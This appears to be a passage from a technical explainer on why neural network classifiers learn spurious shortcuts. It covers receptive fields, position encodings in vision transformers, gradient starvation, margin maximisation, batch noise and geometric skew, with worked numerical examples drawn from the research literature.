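A unit in the first layer of the star-and-moon network covers 5 by 5 pixels. Neighbouring units are two pixels apart, so a 5 by 5 filter in the second layer extends this by 4 × 2 pixels in each direction, and in the third layer the spacing has doubled again:

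- Layer 1: 5 pixels
- Layer 2: 5 + 4 × 2 = 13 pixels
- Layer 3: 13 + 4 × 4 = 29 pixels

A patch of 29 by 29 pixels is about 2% of a 200 by 200 canvas. An edge can affect the response to a white pixel only if it is within about 28 pixels of that pixel, and roughly half of the canvas is further than that from every edge. In the Red-Green images, the edges were always close, because the images were only 32 pixels wide and the blocks were about 8 pixels from the top or bottom. Kayhan and van Gemert do not give the filter size for that network, but with its strides, each final unit would cover a patch 17 pixels wide if the filters were 3 by 3, or 33 pixels wide if they were 5 by 5.

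The arrangement of the stars and moons also makes it harder for the network to classify shapes by position. In the Red-Green data, being near the top edge was enough to determine a shape's class. In the star-and-moon data, half of the shapes near the top edge are stars and half are moons, so a network would need both the height and the side. After pooling, the output layer can only add up evidence, so it combines evidence from the top edge and the right edge as a·u + b·v + c. As at the start, a sum of this form cannot represent the exclusive-or. The network would need a unit that covers both edges at once, which is only possible in a corner. The corner squares within reach of two edges measure about 28 by 28 pixels each and together make up 8% of the canvas. For a shape outside these squares, the borders provide no usable clue to its class.

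This argument holds with or without padding, so it applies to the star-and-moon network even though the paper's appendix does not mention padding. Other differences between the star-and-moon and Red-Green networks may have mattered. The star-and-moon network averaged its responses, which dilutes the effect of a few units at the edge, while the Red-Green network took the maximum, which a single unit can determine. Telling a star from a moon is also easier than telling the order of two blocks, because the number of white pixels is enough to distinguish the shapes.

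A simple test of this explanation would be to train the same network on images where the stars are always near the top edge, the moons are always near the bottom, and both have equal areas. The network might well learn position.

### Position in vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which handle position differently. A typical one cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, or vector. In each layer, attention updates every patch's vector with a weighted mixture of the others. Attention ignores the order of the patches, so without further information the network could not distinguish an image from the same patches shuffled. Designers therefore supply the position explicitly. An absolute encoding adds a learned vector for each location to the vector of the patch there. A rotary encoding instead adjusts attention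 according to how many rows and columns apart two patches are.

An absolute encoding should make the star-and-moon shortcut easy to learn. Every patch carries information about its location, so the layers that process patches one by one can learn to respond positively to white in a star quarter and negatively to white in a moon quarter. Averaging these responses over all patches gives the same linear position rule.

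Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, ran a comparable experiment on four standard datasets. They added a white 4 by 4 square to each training image and chose its location according to the image's class. The squares looked alike, so they indicated the class only by their location. All the networks lost much of their accuracy on test images without the squares. Transformers with position encodings lost the most, fully connected networks lost less, and convolutional networks lost the least. Transformers without position encodings did nearly as well as the convolutional networks in the reported results, but the abstract singles out transformers without position encodings as especially prone to the shortcut. The paper does not explain this contradiction, so its evidence on that point is weak.

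In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) traced where several trained models of each kind keep this information. In the models with absolute encodings, about 20 of the 3,840 internal features the researchers extracted acted as coordinates, most of them responding to a band of one or two rows or columns. These models also used position to classify images, since swapping the coordinate features between an image's patches, with the pixels unchanged, lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 24 to 31 percentage points more than a control swap that kept positions intact.

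Mannes and colleagues found that networks with rotary encodings can infer absolute position from the image borders, as convolutional networks can, even though these encodings specify only the offsets between patches. From the vectors in an early block, they could recover the correct row or column for 95 to 100% of patches at the edge of the image, but for only 14 to 56% of those at the centre, where guessing would give 7%. A patch at the edge has neighbours on one side only, much like a pixel at the edge of a convolutional grid.

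How much information about position remains at the end of the network depends on the training. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) took microscope images that look much the same all over and fitted a linear formula to predict each patch's coordinates from its final vector. The formula explained 97% of the variation in position for DINOv3, a model with rotary encodings that learned from images without labels, but only 7% for a transformer trained to classify labelled photographs. Mannes and colleagues could read position almost perfectly from an early block of a classifier. The two results are compatible because a classifier can use position in its early layers and discard much of it later.

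A classifier trained on a model's features can use leftover position information as a shortcut. Materials scientists often label a few spots in a microscope image and train a small classifier on a transformer's features to label the rest. With so few examples, location can predict the label by accident. Pawlowsky and colleagues show cases where classifiers trained on the features of DINOv2, an earlier model in the same series, failed to find some materials in the centre or at the bottom of the image. They replaced the model's position encoding with one that depends only on the distance between patches, measured as if the image wrapped around, and retrained the model to reproduce its original features. Their linear test could then no longer recover position from the features of microscope images, and the labels became more even across the image.

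Removing position information can help or hurt, depending on the dataset. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025) trained transformers with and without position encodings on several datasets. On satellite images, where a river or a road can be anywhere, the network did better without the encodings. On photographs of house numbers, it did much worse without them, because position was a core feature of the task, which was to name the middle digit and ignore its neighbours.

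## How gradient descent comes to rely on the easier feature

The position rule is linear in the pixels, so a linear classifier learns it in one gradient step. The shape in each image predicts the label just as well, but the network makes little use of it even as training continues, because a second feature barely reduces the cross-entropy loss once the first one classifies the images correctly.

### Gradient starvation

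The previous section's gradient for a linear classifier contained the factor 1/(1 + e^(ys)), where s is an example's score and y its label. In this section, the example's margin is m = y·s, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. (Dividing m by the length of the weight vector gives the distance that the previous section called the margin.) In a deeper network, the same factor multiplies the example's contribution to the gradient of every weight:

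g = 1/(1 + e^m)

The factor g is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.01 at a margin of 4.6. Because g applies to the whole example, when an easy feature makes g small, the image also contributes little to training any harder feature it contains.

For a small numerical example, suppose that every training example contains an easy and a hard feature, both perfectly predictive, and that the margin is the sum of their contributions, w and u. The easy contribution w starts at 0 and grows at the rate g. The hard contribution u starts at 0.0001 and grows at the rate u·g. The extra u is there because a harder feature usually needs weights in several layers to work together, and while some of those weights are small, the gradients of the others are small too. Solving the two equations gives these values, with time in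 arbitrary units:

| Training time | Probability of the correct label | g | Hard feature's contribution | The same, without the easy feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0009 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.9 |

The hard feature's contribution reaches 1 at about time 20 when it is the only feature, but at about time 17,000 when the easy feature is also present. It keeps growing, but each tenfold increase takes about ten times as long as the previous one, and most training runs end long before it reaches 1. If the easy feature disappeared at time 100, the classifier would have a margin of 0.01, which a small amount of noise would overwhelm.

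The name for this effect, gradient starvation, comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which studied features of unequal frequency. There, a feature present in every example of a class slowed the learning of one present in only some of them. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of unequal strength and gave it a formal definition. They consider a very wide network, whose output changes almost linearly with its weights during training. They collect the gradients of its outputs, one row per training example, in a matrix and split that matrix into independent directions. Each direction is a "feature", with a strength s_j and a final response z_j, which measures how much the trained network uses it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

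dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

so that making feature 1 stronger lowers the network's final response to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens under cross-entropy when two features overlap slightly in the training examples and feature 1 is the stronger.

Their theorem assumes weight decay, a penalty that constantly shrinks the weights. The numerical example has no such penalty, so starvation only delays when the network learns the weaker feature. With weight decay, training settles where the shrinking balances the gradient, and the weaker feature stays weak no matter how long training lasts. However, the theorem's "features" are mathematical directions that need not correspond to anything like shape or position, and real networks change their internal features during training, which the linear approximation rules out.

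Pezeshki and colleagues also show the effect in an ordinary small network with 500 hidden units, which had to separate two curved bands of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the bands, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly, opening a narrow straight gap between the bands, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the Adam optimiser did not bring back the curved boundary.

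They illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can reach zero loss by learning chess or by learning to read the arrows, and once it reads the arrows, almost no gradient remains to teach it chess. In their view, the fault is that the network learns only the arrows. This gradient starvation can help when the test data have the same arrows, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker features that may be noise.

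### Digits joined to photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues gave an early demonstration with images in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They combined images from two standard datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Each image in the first class showed a zero and a car, one above the other, and each image in the second class showed a one and a truck. The digit is the easier half, but the photograph is almost as informative, since a network trained to tell the cars from the trucks without the digits reached 95.4% accuracy.

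Shah and colleagues trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 of these joined images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half the networks used, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digits shuffled the networks' scores between the two classes, while replacing the photographs left the scores essentially unchanged. The unchanged scores are stronger evidence than accuracy alone that the networks ignored the photographs, because a network that used the photograph even a little should have become less confident when a truck appeared with a zero.

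They also tested artificial data, for which they could define a feature's simplicity exactly as the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly using that feature. One input needed a single threshold. In up to 249 others, the two classes alternated in bands, so a boundary needed several pieces. A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units used only the simple input. When the researchers removed that input, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy, so neither the network's capacity nor the amount of data had prevented it from learning them. Nobody has counted the pieces for the photographs, so calling the digit "simpler" rests on analogy and on how easily networks learn it.

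*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended the test to all ten digits, each paired with one of the ten kinds of photograph. The labels came from the photographs, but when the test set paired digits and photographs at random, the network still relied mainly on the digits.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to the original two-class images and found a way to make a small, fully connected four-layer network use the photographs. Yunis first trained the network normally, then decomposed each layer's weight matrix to find the three input patterns the layer responded to most strongly. Yunis then retrained the network from new random weights, using a modified form of gradient descent that blocked those patterns in every layer. Each further round of training blocked three more patterns per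 layer.

After every round, Yunis swapped one half of each test image for the same half from the opposite class. In the first round, swapping the digits caused almost 100% errors, while swapping the photographs changed nothing. In late rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors of 60% or more, while swapping the digits caused errors below the chance level of 50%. The network could therefore have learned the photographs from the start, but it relied on them only when little else was left. The strongest patterns in the first layer were at first detectors for each digit, then increasingly fine strokes. The photograph half became prominent only after the blocking had removed most of the digit signal. Accuracy on ordinary test images also fell from round to round, because the network was replacing a reliable feature with a harder one.

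Blocking failed when Yunis treated all of a layer's weights as one long list instead of a matrix, probably because a new solution can easily avoid a few blocked directions in so large a space and still use the same features. Muon, a recent optimiser that strengthens the weaker directions of each update, did not help either. The method also did not carry over to larger image classifiers. Yunis combined several of these networks trained with blocking and tested their features on a related task. They scored 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for networks trained independently. Yunis suspects that the larger networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form. Penalising each new network for representing images in the same way as earlier ones worked better on image classification, but gave no gain in language modelling.

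### The push for wide margins

Starvation explains why the network learns the harder feature late. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that longer training does not correct the mistake because cross-entropy favours a solution that uses the shortcut, even though the core feature alone could bring the loss to zero.

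They demonstrate this with a linear classifier and examples of 300 numbers each. The first number is the spurious feature, which is 10 times the label in 90% of the training examples and −10 times the label in the rest. The second is the core feature, which always equals the label. The other 298 are random noise. The classifier could put all its weight on the second number and never make a mistake. After 50,000 epochs on 1,000 examples, it classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on a test set in which the spurious feature disagreed with the label 90% of the time. Its test accuracy was about 90% when the spurious feature agreed with the label and about 30% when it disagreed. The training loss had fallen to around one billionth, so gradient descent had not got stuck.

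Cross-entropy is never exactly zero, so once a linear classifier gets every training example right, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its weights. As the weights grow, their direction gradually approaches the one with the widest margin. This is the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, so the classifier comes to rely on the features that allow the shortest vector.

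The core feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1. The spurious feature is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 does the same for the majority group. That weight gives the minority examples a margin of −1, but the classifier can repair them one at a time by memorising their noise. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that there are 1,000 noise inputs and that only 10 of the 1,000 training examples belong to the minority group. The noise values of one example then have a squared length of about 1,000. Adding 0.002 times those values, with the sign of the label, to the weights raises that example's margin by 2 and barely affects the others. Ten such repairs and the spurious weight give a vector of length

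√(0.1² + 10 × 0.002² × 1,000) = √0.05 ≈ 0.22

The repairs slightly disturb the other 990 examples, and compensating for this raises the length to roughly 0.35, still far below 1. The classifier with the widest margin therefore uses the shortcut and memorises the exceptions. On a new minority example, the memorised noise doesn't help and the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Puli and colleagues prove a general version. If the minority group makes up less than a tenth of the training set, there are enough noise inputs for the size of that group, and the spurious feature is large enough, then the widest-margin classifier very probably relies more on the spurious feature than on the core feature, and its accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples, a case in which researchers usually worry less about shortcuts.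 The theorem does not give values for its constants, so it cannot be used to check whether a particular dataset meets these conditions.

A second theorem supports the diagnosis. A shortcut raises the margins of the majority group and lowers those of the minority group, so a classifier with the same margin on every example should not rely on it. Puli and colleagues prove that in their task, with fewer inputs than examples, such a classifier puts weight only on the core feature. They also tested four losses that penalise large margins in place of cross-entropy. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, these raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. Each figure averages only two training runs, but the results suggest that favouring large margins also contributes to reliance on shortcuts in real networks.

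This appears to conflict with the work of Shah and colleagues, largely because the two groups measure the margin in different places. Shah's group argues that networks end up with margins that are needlessly narrow, since a classifier using both the digit and the photograph would be harder to fool. A linear classifier has only one margin, in the input. In a deep network, as Pezeshki and colleagues point out, training can widen the margin among the internal features while leaving it narrow in the pixels.

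Puli and colleagues also argue that the other two explanations do not cover their example. Both of its features are linear, so a preference for linear over nonlinear features cannot explain why the network relies on one rather than the other, and the example violates an assumption behind the starvation theorem. The objection to the theorem is fair, but the general mechanism still operates, since the large spurious feature quickly shrinks g on the majority group. Starvation seems to describe early training better, while the push for margins seems to better describe the solution that training reaches.

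The margin argument applies less directly to the stars and moons, which have no minority group. When the correlation is perfect, a position rule can give every image the same margin, so equal margins would not favour shape. A rule that reaches a given margin with small weights still has an advantage, as position did over counting pixels.

### An exclusive-or with a linear shortcut

In Puli and colleagues' example, both features are linear. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a network that needs a nonlinear rule for the core feature. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they are equal. The third number, x₃, equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, which form the minority group. The remaining numbers are noise.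 The core feature is therefore the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, which no linear rule can compute, and the shortcut is the single input x₃. In the stars-and-moons example, the exclusive-or was in the shortcut, and a linear rule on the pixels could compute it.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero. Each unit has incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and all the weights start at small random values. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers on the cross-entropy loss. It uses new examples at every step, so the network cannot memorise its exceptions the way the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues did.

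Training goes through three phases. The first lasts about √(log d / d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. During this phase, each unit's weight on x₃ comes to match the sign of its outgoing weight, so every unit pushes the output towards x₃.

In the second phase, which lasts about (log log d)/η steps, these two weights increase each other's gradients and the weight on x₃ grows exponentially. The core feature grows at a similar rate, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 for 10,000 inputs, because neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label on its own. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction equals x₃ on almost every example.

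The third phase takes up most of the training. The majority examples now have large positive margins of about γ, and the minority examples have negative margins of about −γ. The factor g on the majority group is then about e^(−γ), so the weight on x₃ grows ever more slowly and the core feature hardly grows at all. This is gradient starvation in a network that learns its own features, without the linear approximation. The minority examples still have a g close to 1 and could train the core feature, but there are too few of them to make a difference.

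According to the theorem, accuracy after about (log d)/η steps is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, for some constant C. As d grows, the two accuracies approach 1 and 0. Margalit Glasgow had earlier shown that the same kind of network learns the exclusive-or in about that many steps when there is no shortcut. The shortcut therefore prevents the network from learning the exclusive-or in that time.

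The main condition is that the correlation must be nearly perfect, with λ much smaller than 1/log d. With d = 10,000 inputs, 1/log d is about 0.11, so the minority group must make up far less than 11% of the data. The theorem also covers only the stated number of training steps, so the network might still learn the exclusive-or later.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network does learn the core feature when λ stays constant as d grows. The weight on x₃ stops growing when the network's confidence matches the reliability of x₃, which is 80% when 20% of examples are exceptions. At that point, the average of g over all examples is 2λ(1 − λ). This is 0.32 for λ = 0.2 but only 0.002 for λ = 0.001, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. Exceptions therefore preserve some gradient from which the network can learn the core feature.

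For a single idealised unit, they derive how long the core feature then takes to overtake the spurious one. If the core feature starts at a strength of 0.01, their formula gives these times, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate:

| Minority share λ | Average g when the spurious feature stops growing | Time until the core feature overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 11 |
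| 0.01 | 0.02 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 404 |

Their simulations with 100 inputs broadly agree. In a run with 10% exceptions, the core feature stayed suppressed while the weight on x₃ levelled off. With a large enough share of exceptions, several units learned the core feature around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Separate sets of units then represented the two features, and the network never entirely stopped representing the spurious one. There is still no proof for the full network.

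### Batch size and noise

Li and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about stochastic gradient descent. They assume that the network already contains separate subnetworks for recognising the core feature and the shortcut, and they model training as a game between the examples. At each step, an example's gradient mainly trains either the core subnetwork (the core strategy) or the shortcut subnetwork (the shortcut strategy). The example's payoff is the reduction in its own loss. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads, apart from rare random switches.

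The core strategy can do better than the shortcut strategy if all examples follow it, but the shortcut strategy is safer when the population is mixed. Full-batch gradient descent computes each step from the whole training set, so how well a strategy does depends on the average mix of strategies in the population. Li and colleagues prove that all examples then end up with the shortcut strategy. In small batches, the mix varies by chance, and the core strategy does well in the batches that happen to contain mostly core-strategy examples. They prove that the whole population ends up with the core strategy under these conditions.

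They also find that noise from random batches reduces reliance on the shortcut, while noise in the images can increase it. In their test data, the digits were mostly red in one class and mostly green in the other. Colour accounted for 25% of the variation between images, and the class of digit for 17%. When they added random noise to the pixels, the network relied more on colour, although the noise contained no information about the label. They attribute this to noise obscuring weaker features first.

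On the same coloured digits, they compared full-batch training with batches of 128. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly. The gradients of the full-batch network grouped the images by colour and those of the small-batch network grouped them by digit, which fits the theory. Accuracy on an i.i.d. test set was 97.10% for full-batch training and 98.06% for small batches. Colour agreed with the label in only 90% of the images, so a network that used colour alone could score at most 90%. Even if all the errors were in the other 10%, the full-batch network classified at least 71% of those images correctly and the small-batch network at least 80.6%. Full-batch training therefore did not prevent the network from learning the digits, and the benefit of small batches was modest.

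Puli and colleagues report a related effect in networks trained with cross-entropy to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. Changing the learning rate and weight decay shifted accuracy in the worst group by more than 20 percentage points. They attribute the better results to large values of these settings, which make training unstable and so keep the margins from growing. This supports the idea that noisier gradient descent makes networks rely less on shortcuts, though the mechanism differs from the one Li and colleagues propose.

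At first sight, Li and colleagues contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose network learns the shortcut under mini-batch training. The two theorems make very different assumptions:

| | LaBonte and Muthukumar | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | small random weights | separate core and shortcut subnetworks |
| Loss | cross-entropy | squared error |
| Batches | very large, with new examples at each step | small parts of a fixed training set |
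| Result for mini-batches | shortcut dominates | core feature dominates |

The results do not conflict. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires batches so large that chance differences between them hardly matter, which makes their setting closer to the full-batch case of Li and colleagues, where both theories predict that the network will favour the shortcut. Their network must also form its core subnetwork from scratch, and when the correlation is nearly perfect, it fails to do so in the time covered by the theorem. Li and colleagues assume that this subnetwork already exists. They found separate units for colour and digit in a trained network, which gives the assumption some support. Separate units also appeared in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, but only when exceptions to the correlation were common.

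The choice of loss also affects which feature a network relies on. Squared error penalises margins that are too large as well as too small, whereas cross-entropy always rewards wider margins. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the only classifier with zero squared error uses the core feature alone, and full-batch descent with a small enough learning rate would eventually find it. The claim that full-batch training favours shortcuts therefore depends on the assumed subnetworks and cannot hold for every model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their batches divide up a weighted count of examples instead of the actual images, so the match with real mini-batch training is approximate.

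Small batches did not keep the fully connected network from learning position in the star-and-moon experiment. Each batch had 100 images, close to the 128 that Li and colleagues used, and none contained an exception to the position rule.

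## What happens when the correlation is imperfect

In the star-and-moon training set, position predicted the shape without exception. If 5% of the shapes had appeared in the wrong quarters, the position rule would have failed on 200 of the 4,000 training images, while a rule based on shape would still have fit all of them. Networks often keep a shortcut that some of their training examples contradict, as the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues did when 10% of its examples were exceptions.

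That classifier had a spurious feature ten times as large as the core feature. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from a simpler dataset in which the two features have the same size. The core feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the spurious feature is also +1 or −1 and usually agrees with the label. Every example is one of four points at the corners of a square, and the line that separates the labels with the widest margin ignores the spurious feature. Any weight on that feature would raise the margins of the majority group but lower those of the minority group, and only the smallest margin counts. Gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the widest margin, so it should eventually ignore the spurious feature, even if very few examples break the correlation. Real networks often fail to ignore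 it on data with the same four groups, so the simple dataset must lack some property of real data that causes the failure.

### The stronger feature leads at first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the shortcut to lead early in training. Let a be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let b_s and b_c be the strengths of the spurious and core features. The shortcut leads when

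b_s(2a − 1) > b_c

A linear classifier with two inputs shows where this comes from. The core input is √b_c · y, where y is the label. The spurious input is √b_s · z, where z is +1 or −1 and equals y in a share a of the examples. If the weights start at zero, each weight initially receives a gradient of the same size from every example. For the core weight, these gradients all have the same sign, so the core feature's contribution to the margin grows at the rate b_c/2. For the spurious weight, a share a of the gradients have one sign and the rest have the other, so the spurious feature's contribution grows at the rate b_s(2a − 1)/2.

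With a = 0.95, b_s = 2 and b_c = 1, the left side is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is more than 1. At the start of training, the margin of a majority example grows at the rate 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, while that of a minority example changes at the rate 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the classifier at first gets worse on minority examples. With these strengths, the shortcut's contribution to the margin initially grows faster than the other feature's whenever a is above 0.75. If the two features were equally strong, this could not happen under any imperfect correlation.

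Solving the equations for this classifier numerically shows what happens next (time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps):

| Training time | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Probability of the correct label, majority | The same, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

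The classifier gets the exceptions wrong until about time 15 and right from then on. The shortcut's early lead is therefore temporary in this model, so it cannot explain why trained networks still fail.

Fazla and Hashemi's proof covers only the start of training and assumes that separate weights process the two features. They also observed the early lead in an ordinary deep network, a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The network's response to the background alone levelled off much sooner than its response to the bird alone. In an extended version of the theoretical model, feature strengths vary between examples, and predictions for an exception with a faint background and a clear bird can improve from the first training step.

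### The cost of fitting every example by the core feature

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, core features vary in real data, unlike on the square. There, all examples of a class have the same core value, so fitting a thousand of them is no harder than fitting one. Some handwritten digits, however, are much harder to classify than others. Nagarajan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using a large set of random nonlinear features of each image. The more images they included, the longer the weight vector had to be to give every image a margin of at least 1. They found the same for small colour photographs. They do not prove why this happens but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples.

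The minority group is small, so a short weight vector on the core features can fit it, while fitting the whole training set with those features takes a longer one. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in length a geometric skew.

Suppose that fitting all the examples by the core features takes a vector of length 10, and fitting only the exceptions takes a vector of length 1. The spurious feature is +1 or −1. A weight of 1 on it gives every majority example a margin of 1 and every exception a margin of −1. The core features must then add 2 to the margin of each exception, which takes a vector of length 2. If these core weights do not push any majority example the wrong way, the whole classifier has length

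√(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2

This is much shorter than 10, so the classifier with the widest margin uses the shortcut.

The same numbers give a lower bound on how heavily the classifier relies on the spurious feature. If the spurious weight is w, the core features must supply a margin of at least 1 − w on every example, which requires core weights of length at least 10(1 − w). Since the total length is at most 2.2, w is at least 0.78. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers a majority example's margin by at least 1.55, so the classifier misclassifies any such example whose margin was 1.

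In their general theorem, r is the length needed for the exceptions divided by the length needed for all the examples. In simplified form, the spurious weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

As exceptions become rarer, r approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. When the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole training set, r is 1 and w is 0.

Unlike the example of Puli and colleagues, the geometric skew doesn't require noise inputs or an unusually large spurious feature. In the digit task, Nagarajan and colleagues varied the share of training examples in which a spurious number agreed with the label from 50% to 100%, then reversed the correlation in the test. The widest-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation rose. A deep network trained on photographs containing a line whose colour correlated with the class lost at least ten percentage points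 of accuracy when the correlation changed.

### Slow unlearning

Nagarajan and colleagues found a second mechanism, statistical skew, which affects even the square of four points. The widest-margin classifier does not use the spurious feature there, but gradient descent takes an extremely long time to reach that classifier.

They replace cross-entropy with the exponential loss e^(−m), where m is the margin. The two losses behave almost identically once the margins are large, and the exponential loss has an exact solution. For features of equal strength and weights that start at zero, the weights at time t satisfy

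core weight + spurious weight = ln(1 + 2at)

core weight − spurious weight = ln(1 + 2(1 − a)t)

With a = 0.95, this gives:

| Time t | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight divided by core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.98 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The spurious weight rises towards ½ ln(a/(1 − a)), which is 1.47 here, and never shrinks. It loses influence only because the core weight keeps growing. The core weight grows logarithmically, because the gradients shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. Gradient descent learns the correlation in the first steps, when the gradients are large, and the tiny gradients that remain correct it only slowly.

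This classifier still gets all four points right, so slow unlearning alone does not make it fail when the correlation reverses. But the leftover weight on the spurious feature makes it vulnerable to other changes, such as a background that is more vivid than usual. At time 100, a reversed spurious feature would change the answer if it were 2.7 times as large as in training.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a training set with two copies of each image, one in which a spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then built a second set from the same images, repeating the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Repeating an image does not change which classifier has the widest margin, so the second set had a statistical skew but no geometric one. Networks trained on the second set relied more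 on the spurious feature than those trained on the first, both in the digit task and on colour photographs.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature when both skews are absent, provided the core feature is perfectly reliable and a few other simplifying conditions hold. They expect deep networks on real data to have further causes of failure.

### Larger networks and memorised exceptions

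An overparameterised network has more than enough weights to fit every training example. A network with more weights can more easily memorise exceptions instead of learning a rule that covers them. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies how this memorisation affects reliance on shortcuts.

Sagawa and colleagues used two tasks, telling waterbirds from landbirds and recognising blond hair in photographs of faces, where hair colour correlates with gender. Combining the two labels with the two values of the spurious feature gives four groups in each task. The researchers increased the weight of the small groups in the loss until all four counted equally, and measured the test error in the worst group.

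| | Best small model | Models that fit all training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, worst-group error | 25.6% | over 60% for the largest |
| Waterbirds, worst-group error | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

Average test error improved with size in both tasks, so someone who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger models.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also points out that the harm from size depends on reweighting. Without reweighting, the worst-group error was high at every model size, so large models lose a benefit that small models get from reweighting. A small model cannot fit every example, so a heavier penalty on examples that break the correlation pushes it towards a rule that works for them. A large model can fit every example regardless of its weight in the loss. In the linear case, the widest-margin classifier is the same with and without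 reweighting.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that, among the solutions that fit all the training data, large models tend to learn those that memorise the fewest examples. In their artificial dataset, 90% of the 3,000 training examples belonged to the majority group. The core feature consisted of 100 very noisy numbers, and even a rule that averaged them would misclassify about 16% of the examples, or roughly 480. The spurious feature had almost no noise, so a model that used it would have to memorise only the 300 exceptions. Large models did use it, and their worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the groups were the same size, using the spurious feature would have left 1,500 exceptions to memorise, and larger models had lower worst-group error than smaller ones.

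For a linear model with many noise inputs, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the weight norm needed to fit the training data grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole training set if it uses the noisy core feature. Unlike in the original puzzle, their core feature is unreliable, so the spurious feature adds information about the training distribution. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves that relying on a spurious feature can lower the loss on such data.

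### Availability against predictivity

The inequality at the start of this section takes a feature's strength as given. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) investigated what makes a feature strong, using artificial data in which they could set predictivity and availability separately.

For each example, they first chose a label y, +1 or −1. They then drew a core value z_c and a shortcut value z_s from normal distributions with means μ_c·y and μ_s·y and a variance of 1. Within each class, the two values had a correlation of 0.6. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its value has the same sign as the label. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a mean of 1.04 gives 85%. Finally, they turned the two values into an input of 100 numbers:

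x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s

Here w_c and w_s are random directions of length 1, and the factors α_c and α_s set the availability of each feature. Multiplying a feature by 64 makes it more prominent in the input but no more informative about the label.

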